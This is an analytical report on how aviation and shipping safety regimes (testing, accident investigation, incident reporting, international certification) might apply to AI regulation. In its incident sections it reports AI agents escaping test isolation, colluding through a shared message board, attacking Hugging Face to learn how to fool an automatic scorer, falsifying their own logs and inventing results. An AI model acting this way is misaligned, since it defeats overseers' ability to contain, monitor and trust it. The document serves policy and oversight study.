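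A test can give strong evidence that a model has a skill, such as when the model breaks into a realistic test network without help. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used poor instructions, too little computing power or the wrong tools. A regulator needs an upper limit on the model's abilities, and testing would give only a lower one.

The rule of three also applies to tests of safeguards. Suppose testers send 10,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar requests would get through. A service that receives a million such requests a year could still answer up to about 300 of them.

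Attackers also look for weak points, share what they find and try again, so their requests aren't random. If each attempt had an independent 3-in-10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A skilled attacker would probably need far fewer. For a model on a company's own servers, a safety test should include the company's defences against persistent attackers, but a downloaded copy runs without those defences.

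A model may also behave differently because it is in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested. A wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so aviation has no well-developed method for handling this problem. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and study the model's internal activity, but neither method yet gives a failure rate that a regulator could compare with aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

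### Testing a few hazards or regulating each use

Regulators can test for a few severe hazards, as Amodei proposes, without a complete list of a model's uses. They could check whether the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon or can carry out a damaging cyberattack, and not test its poetry or tax advice. Aviation regulators do something similar when they work back from a crash to its possible causes.

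Wang and colleagues would accept model-level rules based on technical features only under three conditions: regulating uses is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. There is a good case that help with biological weapons meets the first two, since the person misusing the model won't apply for a licence. But Wang and colleagues also criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have made developers assess the potential for critical harm before release. They argue that assessing the model alone leaves out how users and organisations shape the harm.

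Hazard tests are still useful despite that criticism. If an expert can show before release that a model supplies a missing step in making a pathogen, a regulator has a good reason to act without knowing who will use it. But the criticism does limit what a regulator can conclude from a pass. An aircraft with a type certificate has met a long list of requirements for its intended use, whereas a pass on four hazard tests means only that particular testers did not find those four dangers in the model at a particular time.

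For everything else, governments can regulate each application. Financial regulators already oversee banks, and medical regulators oversee hospitals. McDermid and colleagues mention a language model given extra training to plan voyages for autonomous ships. A maritime authority could test whether the model's routes have enough water depth, follow traffic rules and stay far enough from rocks, and it could require a separate program to reject unsafe routes. The authority would know the ship, the task and the operator, so most of shipping's existing methods would still work.

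*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) also favours testing complete systems in use, through independent certification that lets buyers compare them. It concedes that many organisations may lack the means to make the necessary measurements, and that some critics would prefer regulation to a voluntary certificate. A ranking is easier to produce than proof that a system meets an absolute safety target. It could help a hospital choose between two products, but even the safer one may not be safe enough.

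Regulating AI by application leaves a large gap where nobody has registered a use. For example, the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was in internal use, and a criminal using an open-weight model isn't supervised the way a bank is. To cover such cases, governments need to test the models themselves for hazards, while applying ordinary safety rules to approved uses. Even together, these measures don't cover many moderate harms from unsupervised uses.

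### Who does the testing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a good requirement can fail when the regulator depends too much on the company it regulates. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but this version of MCAS used only one at a time.

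Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The rating made reliance on one sensor look acceptable. Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

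American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and the agency had delegated much of this work to Boeing. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to repeat every calculation. But the employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. In 2021, Boeing admitted in court documents that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training requirements. By then, Congress had passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and protecting them from interference by their managers.

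AI companies have even more control over their tests than Boeing had. For most released models, they chose which dangers to test for, set the thresholds and decided what the results meant. Outside groups have tested some models before release, but the company usually decided how much access and time they got. McDermid and colleagues note that developers also do much of the analysis in traditional safety engineering, but that independent scrutiny generally increases with the possible harm. Frontier AI has no general rule that ties independent scrutiny to possible harm.

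In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. This reverses the arrangement at Boeing, where company employees acted for the regulator. Outsiders would work inside the AI company, where they could see changes to a model during development. An outsider in that position at Boeing might have noticed that MCAS had become much more powerful after its first safety assessment.

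The usefulness of evaluators will depend on terms that a pledge doesn't settle. They need to test versions without safeguards, learn about late changes and report serious concerns to someone outside the company. They also need protection if the company dislikes their findings, especially if it chooses and pays them. A company can promise to act on their advice, but it can't give them a regulator's legal power to stop a release, and it can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The European Commission's power to order its own evaluation of a model is stronger in this respect, though its staff would have to learn quickly about a system they hadn't watched being built.

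### How fast rules and models change

ICAO says a new standard takes about two years on average from the first proposal to adoption. Governments and airlines then need time to prepare. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018, more than four and a half years after the disappearance.

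Shipping rules often change more slowly. A SOLAS amendment normally takes at least 18 months to enter into force after adoption, even though states accept it automatically unless enough of them object. The IMO also groups most amendments into a four-year cycle to spare shipowners constant changes. It began work on autonomous ships in 2017 and plans for a mandatory code to take effect on 1 January 2032.

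A leading AI model can lose its position within weeks. On 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that month, were tied for first place on an index of combined test results from the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it led the index by the 29th. GPT-4, by contrast, kept its lead on a popular user-voted ranking for about a year after its release in March 2023. A three-week lead may be unusually short, but even a year is only half of ICAO's average.

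However, a standard doesn't have to change whenever a new model becomes the most capable. A rule that a model must not give substantial help with making a pathogen could apply to many generations of models, just as the evacuation rule applies to new aircraft. The test methods would change much more often, because newer models may pass old tests easily or have skills the tests never covered. Governments could put the lasting requirement in an agreement and let a technical body update the methods every few months. They would have to trust that body with a lot of power, since a small change in method can determine whether a company may release its product.

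Aviation regulators can also act quickly. In February 2016, ICAO's Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect less than six weeks later. National regulators can be even faster. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a false sensor reading. The order didn't mention MCAS, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

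## Accident rates, investigations and AI incident data

The FAA could respond quickly to the first 737 MAX crash because nobody can overlook the loss of an airliner. Aviation authorities know how many aircraft crash and how many flights take off, and investigators work out why each crash happened, so regulators can tell over the years whether their rules have made flying safer. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because the lists of AI incidents, though growing quickly, rely mostly on news reports, and there is no agreed measure of AI use to compare them with.

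### Accidents per million flights

An accident rate divides the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of activity that could have led to one:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ exposure

Airlines usually measure exposure in departures, because most accidents happen around take-off or landing and even a long flight has only one of each. ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. ICAO (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024.

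| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Whether flying became safer in 2025 depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose, and deaths per billion passengers went up from 65 to 78. According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, 260 of the 387 deaths resulted from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June.

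Chance also affects annual figures. If the true risk was the same in 2024 and 2025, each of the 14 fatal accidents was about equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least as uneven as ten and four would occur about 18% of the time. The drop in fatal accidents is therefore weak evidence that the risk fell.

MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding a flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. No single rule explains the improvement, but figures like these would be unlikely if the safety regime weren't working.

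Even in aviation, organisations count accidents differently. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, while ICAO counted 85, four of them fatal. IATA leaves out accidents that injure people without badly damaging the aircraft, such as falls during turbulence, and it includes charter flights. Both organisations publish their definitions, so an analyst can explain most of the difference.

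Shipping has weaker figures. The insurer Allianz counted 27 total losses among ships of more than 100 gross tonnage in 2024. The world has roughly 110,000 such ships, so about one in 4,000 was lost. But this rate counts a ferry that docks 20 times a day and a tanker that spends weeks in mid-ocean as one ship each, though they face very different dangers. Less serious accidents often go unreported. In 2010, three researchers compared two databases of accidents to Norwegian tankers and concluded that each contained less than half of the accidents. Regulators can still see that far fewer ships are lost now than in the 1990s, when losses exceeded 200 in some years.

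### How a crash changes the rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how states should investigate aircraft accidents. It defines an event as an accident if, between the first person boarding for a flight and the last person leaving, someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major structural damage or goes missing. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days and isn't from natural causes. Officials in different countries can therefore usually agree on whether to count the same event.

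The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative. India is leading the Ahmedabad inquiry, and American investigators are taking part because Boeing is American. Much of the evidence comes from flight recorders. One stores at least the last 25 hours of data on speed, height, engines and controls, and another records voices in the cockpit.

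Under Annex 13, investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they must work separately from any proceedings over blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's rules. It can issue subpoenas, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives engineers and pilots less reason to keep quiet, though regulators and prosecutors can still pursue anyone who was reckless or deliberately broke the law.

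Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The flight recorders' locator beacons had to transmit for only 30 days, and search teams didn't find the recorders until May 2011. French investigators had already recommended beacons that last 90 days, and ICAO made them compulsory from 2018. Investigators used the recordings to establish that ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots had stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. They then recommended changes to pilot training, which they could not have justified from the wreckage alone.

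The investigation process can be slow or break down. Annex 13 asks for a final report within 12 months if possible, but the Ahmedabad investigation was still open more than a year after the crash. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports the airlines' concern that such delays hold back safety improvements. Investigators also can't force anyone to adopt their recommendations. Authorities must reply to a recommendation within 90 days, but they may reject it.

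### Counting AI incidents

The best-known count of AI incidents comes from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to search news articles for events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or plausibly could have. Drawing on the monitor, Zeng and colleagues report a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, which they treat as a sign of growing risk.

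The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, instead accepts reports from anyone, and editors decide whether each one belongs and which reports describe the same event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024. The OECD's total for the same year is about 34 times as high, whereas ICAO's and IATA's figures differ by less than a factor of two. Neither AI total measures how often AI does harm, but an incident database can still help a company learn how other people's hiring software has failed.

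Both databases depend heavily on what journalists write about. If AI caused 20,000 harmful events every year, and newspapers covered 2% of them in 2019 and 39.5% in 2024, the count would rise from 400 to 7,900 even though the number of events stayed the same. Coverage surely grew after ChatGPT made AI a daily news topic in late 2022, though nobody knows by how much. Newspapers are also much more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a faulty program that turns down loan applicants without anyone noticing. If AI accidents become routine, journalists may report fewer of them, and the count may fall while the harm grows.

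#### The choice of exposure

Even with a complete count of incidents, calculating a rate would require a figure for the amount of use. The incident counts in the table below are the OECD's, but the amounts of use are invented for illustration.

| Exposure | Use in 2019 | Use in 2024 | Incident rate in 2019 | Incident rate in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 billion | 4 per million | 7.9 per million | About double |
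| Queries | 10 billion | 500 billion | 40 per billion | 15.8 per billion | Down 60% |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 100,000 | 100 million | 4 per thousand | 0.079 per thousand | Down 98% |

Depending on the row, the same twentyfold rise in incidents makes it appear that risk has doubled, fallen by more than half or almost disappeared, although the arithmetic is correct in every row. The last row is the most misleading, because hardly any of the 2019 incidents can have involved agents. Useful rates would compare agent incidents with agent hours and, for example, wrongful arrests with the number of face-recognition searches by police. General-purpose AI would then need many separate rates, and someone would have to decide which rate covers each new kind of use.

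Developers could supply some of these figures. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows how many queries the model answers and how long its agents work. A regulator could require the company to report both along with its incidents, but nobody has such figures for downloaded models.

Classifying incidents is difficult too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a test in which two experts independently sorted ten incidents by severity, cause and type of risk, then agreed on final labels after discussing their disagreements. Angulo Troconis and Melamed point out in Regroup Playbook that aviation authorities can compare safety data across borders because they share one set of categories. AI has several competing sets, including the five used in MIT's test.

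### What companies must report

Mandatory reports would reduce the dependence on journalists. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to file a first report if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

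California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the attack.

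That summary omits deceptive behaviour by a model, which Jacobs also lists in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. The law covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. In a test designed to measure hacking, some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report this, but no court has decided the question.

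Neither law makes companies publish their incident reports. California's emergency office must issue anonymised summaries from 2027, so the public may learn how many reports the office receives. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has no effect while the incident goes unnoticed, as in the first weeks after an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal.

KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers might have had failures without disclosing them. Meta has since disclosed one. For now, a ranking of companies by known incidents would partly reflect how honest they are about incidents, and more honest companies would tend to rank worse.

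### Attackers who adapt and disasters without precedent

Better reporting would still leave two problems. One is that people who misuse AI adapt to safety measures. Engineers can install a better heater on an aircraft's speed sensor without the ice changing in response, but a fraudster whose account gets blocked can switch to another model or reword a request. A falling rate of known fraud may therefore mean that the safeguards work, or that criminals have moved to methods nobody is counting.

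Aviation has had the same trouble with deliberate attacks. Before September 2001, American airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had mostly wanted money, publicity or a flight to another country. The training was reasonable given decades of cases, but it was disastrous against hijackers who wanted to use the aircraft as weapons. Airlines then installed reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

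There is no accident record for a type of disaster that has never happened. By the rule of three, four years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, and even that assumes that this year's models are as dangerous as those of four years ago. Aviation could learn from crashes because even the worst one left the rest of the industry intact and able to change. If regulators took the same approach to AI and a system helped someone start a pandemic, far more people would die before any lessons were learned.

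### Learning from near misses

Regulators can study near misses as well as accidents. The aviation industry learned to do this after a crash that a shared warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction and descended into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

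Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Annex 13 also requires states to investigate serious incidents involving larger aircraft, such as near collisions, even when nobody gets hurt. Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that the AI industry should build its safety system before a catastrophe rather than learn through accidents, as aviation had to.

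There are already plenty of AI near misses to study. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by leaving a test environment or inventing results. METR (2026) rates such incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and how much it did to avoid detection.

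METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst. The investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would have one advantage over crash investigators, who cannot repeat the flight of Air France 447 with an unblocked speed sensor. Researchers can put a copy of a model into the same situation a hundred times, change one condition and see whether it behaves differently. They could also retrain a model without part of its training data to find out whether that part caused the behaviour.

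Near misses are harder to interpret in AI than in aviation. Two airliners that pass 100 metres apart have clearly come close to a collision. If a model gives a stranger half of a dangerous recipe, the missing half might be easy to work out or might take a skilled team ten years. Researchers can use METR's scales to compare incidents, but not to calculate the probability of a disaster from 44 of them. The approach also depends on someone recording incidents, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model has no reason to report a near miss.

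### The Hugging Face investigations

The nearest thing AI has had to an accident inquiry followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models with reduced safeguards when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July.

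#### Who investigated and what they found

Hugging Face investigated first, but could see only what happened on its own systems. Its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions and thought the agents were probably looking for the solutions to their test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, in which it acknowledged that it might have been able to respond earlier if staff had acted on some of the early signs. The company also found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. An air accident report that left out the crew's instructions would have a serious gap.

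On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, published a separate study at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the answers to their test, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

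This correction could matter a great deal for prevention, because a company that believed the agents' goal was to get the answers might just hide the answers better, which would have done little about agents trying to deceive the scorer. Hugging Face could not have discovered the agents' actual goal from its own server records. Wijk and colleagues could because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, the closest equivalent to a cockpit voice recording.

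The transcripts are less trustworthy than a flight recorder, however. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. They found no large-scale falsification, but acknowledge that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace. Pilots can't rewrite a flight recorder's data mid-flight, and AI developers will need logs that their agents can't change.

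The attack also shows how hard it is to choose an exposure figure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share that took part would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.4% if there were 50,000. Among the 1,200 that had found the shared message board, the share was about 58%. The share of all agents is the better guide to how often an agent in such a test would join an attack, while the share among those that found the board better reflects what happens once agents can talk to each other. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks, so neither figure is much use for predicting how an agent would behave when asked to book a hotel.

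#### How independent the outside researchers were

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times, for a total of six days, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted credits worth about $400,000 to run OpenAI's models. The company expanded their access when they asked for more data. By the last visit, they estimated that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, which is far more than outsiders usually see at an AI company.

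OpenAI set the limits of the study, which concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The researchers could not run the main model involved, so they lacked the great advantage that AI investigations have over aviation ones, the chance to repeat the event. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because there was too much text for three people. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and warn that it made mistakes they didn't notice for some time.

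OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the study, although the authors say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text. NTSB investigators don't have this concern because they don't need an invitation.

#### Who could make OpenAI answer

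Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week late. Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for publication. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and asked for documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. These requests were made by letter, and a company can answer letters selectively. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but only with enough political support.

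California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, so outsiders knew of about a third at most. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims.

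The lawsuit also questions whether OpenAI learned enough from the July incident. On 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its test environment. The complaint says OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is right, detection was much faster than in July, when it took at least a week, but stopping the agent still depended on how quickly people acted.

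OpenAI told NPR that California's lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The objection has some merit, since a company that kept quiet about similar incidents would have given prosecutors less evidence. But voluntary disclosure had left more than 50 incidents out of public view. Aviation deals with this conflict by giving the power to demand evidence to investigators who can't impose penalties. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers looking for causes had no such power, and the official who had it was seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation.

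## Certifying states rather than models, and why states would join

California could sue OpenAI because the company has its headquarters there. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent had entered, could do little more than ask questions. A government in Australia's position might achieve more by judging how well the United States supervises its AI companies than by trying to check the models itself. Trager and colleagues propose a regime based on this idea, in which an international body would assess each state's oversight of AI and other states would restrict trade with those that failed. The FAA similarly assesses a foreign government's oversight before letting that country's airlines expand their flights to the United States.

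### How the International AI Organization would work

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or models. They based its design on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body.

Member states would start by agreeing on minimum standards. Under the standards sketched in the proposal, a certified state would require a licence for each model above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, for each company that does a lot of training, and for each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, and it would have to account for every advanced chip it bought. The suggested threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's, so it would cover many more models.

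IAIO auditors would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would do the rest of the work, such as reviewing a company's plans before training and controlling access to the finished model. A state that couldn't afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

This arrangement helps protect commercial secrets. A company that had found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute would not want an inspector from a rival country to learn how, and under the proposal only its own government would see the details. But the IAIO might need to know about the discovery, because its compute threshold would then be ten times too high. The authors suggest that a state could recommend a stricter standard without explaining why, much as governments give intelligence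 to the IAEA without revealing their sources. They accept that an unexplained recommendation would carry less weight.

Certifying states does not make models easier to identify or test. National regulators would still have to decide when a fine-tuned model needs a new licence and which tests it must pass. But they could try different rules, and governments would not have to agree on those rules in a treaty first.

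#### Trade restrictions that states must adopt

Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to those states. The proposal could also require a state to adopt these restrictions to earn its own certificate.

International agreements often fail because each government would rather leave the burden of punishing an offender to another. Under this version of the IAIO, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its certificate, so failing to act would harm it too.

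The pressure to join would also grow with membership. Suppose a country sells $25 million of AI products a year in each of four foreign markets, and certification would cost it $60 million a year. If two of the markets ban uncertified AI, the country loses $50 million a year by staying out, which is less than the cost of certification. If three do, it loses $75 million, so it joins and adds its own ban. But if one of those three markets later lifts its ban, the country saves money by leaving. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of further departures.

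*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the IAIO could begin with a few major players. By the same reasoning, those few would need very large markets.

The full report cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, though governments may be more willing to attach trade penalties to agreements they already intend to keep.

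### What ICAO and IMO audits measure

ICAO began compulsory audits of states in 1999. Its auditors work through hundreds of questions, such as whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors and whether the law lets it suspend an airline's licence. They then calculate a score:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. ICAO publishes the results, and its auditors can declare a significant safety concern, as they did in India in 2012.

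The score rates a country's regulator, not its aircraft. A low score is a good reason for caution, because a country without inspectors can't check whether its airlines follow the rules. A high score is weaker evidence of safety, since the FAA, one of the best-staffed aviation regulators in the world, certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

Trager and colleagues offer aviation's record as evidence that such regimes work. On the count they use, accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Flying did become safer, but this is little evidence that auditing states works, since much of the improvement came before 1999 and engineers also introduced jet engines, better radar and collision warnings over the same period.

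The IMO made its audits compulsory in 2016. They cover a state's duties towards its own ships, the foreign ships in its ports and the waters off its coast. Auditors list failings instead of calculating a score, and the state draws up a plan to correct them. Foreign ports, not the IMO, impose any penalties.

IMO auditors visit each state about once every seven years, which is too slow even for shipping. Gabon's register filled with sanctioned tankers within six years after a private company took it over, so the whole change could have happened between two audits. In seven years, AI went from GPT-2, which struggled to stay on one subject for a page, to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The IAIO would need to check regulators every few months, or whenever a country's companies made a large advance.

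Other governments also don't have to accept an international auditor's opinion. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the Kyrgyz regulator resolve a significant safety concern. ICAO presented the result as a success, but the EU kept Kyrgyz airlines out until June 2026. Trager and colleagues expect that some leading AI states would likewise do their own assessments, especially if they had technical knowledge they didn't want to share. They warn that this could make an IAIO certificate less desirable. A company would have little use for the certificate if it still had to satisfy US or EU regulators separately.

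### Could customs officers tell which AI went into a product?

An import ban is simplest to apply when the AI is itself the product, such as a chatbot subscription, because a government can identify the seller and order the product blocked. But Trager and colleagues would extend the ban to goods that companies developed with any AI from an uncertified state.

Suppose a German carmaker buys a brake controller from a supplier in Malaysia. The supplier hired a contractor in Vietnam to write some of the software, and one of the contractor's programmers used an open-weight model from an uncertified country. A customs officer in Hamburg would see only a metal box. Even if she could read the code, she couldn't tell it from code written by a person or another model. The contractor may not know which model its programmer used. If the programmer had worked in Hamburg, there would have been no import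 to inspect.

Trager and colleagues point out that the timber trade has a similar problem, because a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other plank. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsible forestry, addresses this by certifying every business that handles the wood on its way to the shop. Trager and colleagues mention that software can attach a comparable record to a digital file, but attaching one is voluntary, and the record disappears if someone copies the text into a new file. Laboratories can often identify a tree's species, and sometimes its region, from a sample of wood, but they have no such test for a few lines of code.

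Governments could instead make importers prove where their AI came from. Since June 2022, American customs officials have presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer can show otherwise. A similar rule for AI would have some effect on large companies. A carmaker that risked losing access to Europe would forbid its suppliers to use unapproved models and might check their records. But small suppliers would struggle to prove that they had not used a particular model, and a company that lied carefully would still pass the checks.

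The import ban would therefore put real pressure on AI companies that sell openly to large businesses, but much less on developers who give models away. It wouldn't affect someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, since he has no goods to import.

#### Restricting exports to uncertified states

Export controls on models raise a related problem, because an AI company may not know where its customers are from. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported way to bypass their safeguards raised concern. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Without much better identity checks, an IAIO rule against serving customers in uncertified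 states would cut off many people in certified ones.

### What trade law would allow

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate arbitrarily between each other's goods. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that their proposed import and export restrictions are compatible with these promises, at least on a first reading. WTO agreements let a government restrict trade to protect life or health if the measure is not disguised protectionism. They also encourage governments to base technical rules on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

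The authors expect that a restriction might have to pass the WTO's "necessity test", which weighs four factors:

- how important the public interest behind the measure is;
- how much the measure contributes to its aim;
- how severely it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They are confident that AI safety is important, and think its importance would help justify even a severe restriction. They say that how much the measure contributes and what alternatives exist would depend on its design, and that it would probably pass if it was effective against AI risks. But if customs officers can't tell which AI went into a brake controller, a ban on brake controllers contributes little to safety, and the exporting country has a strong argument against it.

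The paper also cites an exception for essential security interests. One of the clauses it relies on covers measures "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations", which does not obviously describe routine safety rules.

Another difficulty is that the ban concerns how a company made a product, while the product itself may be harmless. Trager and colleagues say the exceptions "arguably" cover such a ban, and a dispute about shrimp supports them. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. Nobody can tell from a shrimp how it was caught, so the United States judged the exporting country's rules. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it, because the United States had demanded a programme essentially the same as its own and had negotiated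 seriously with some countries but not others. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

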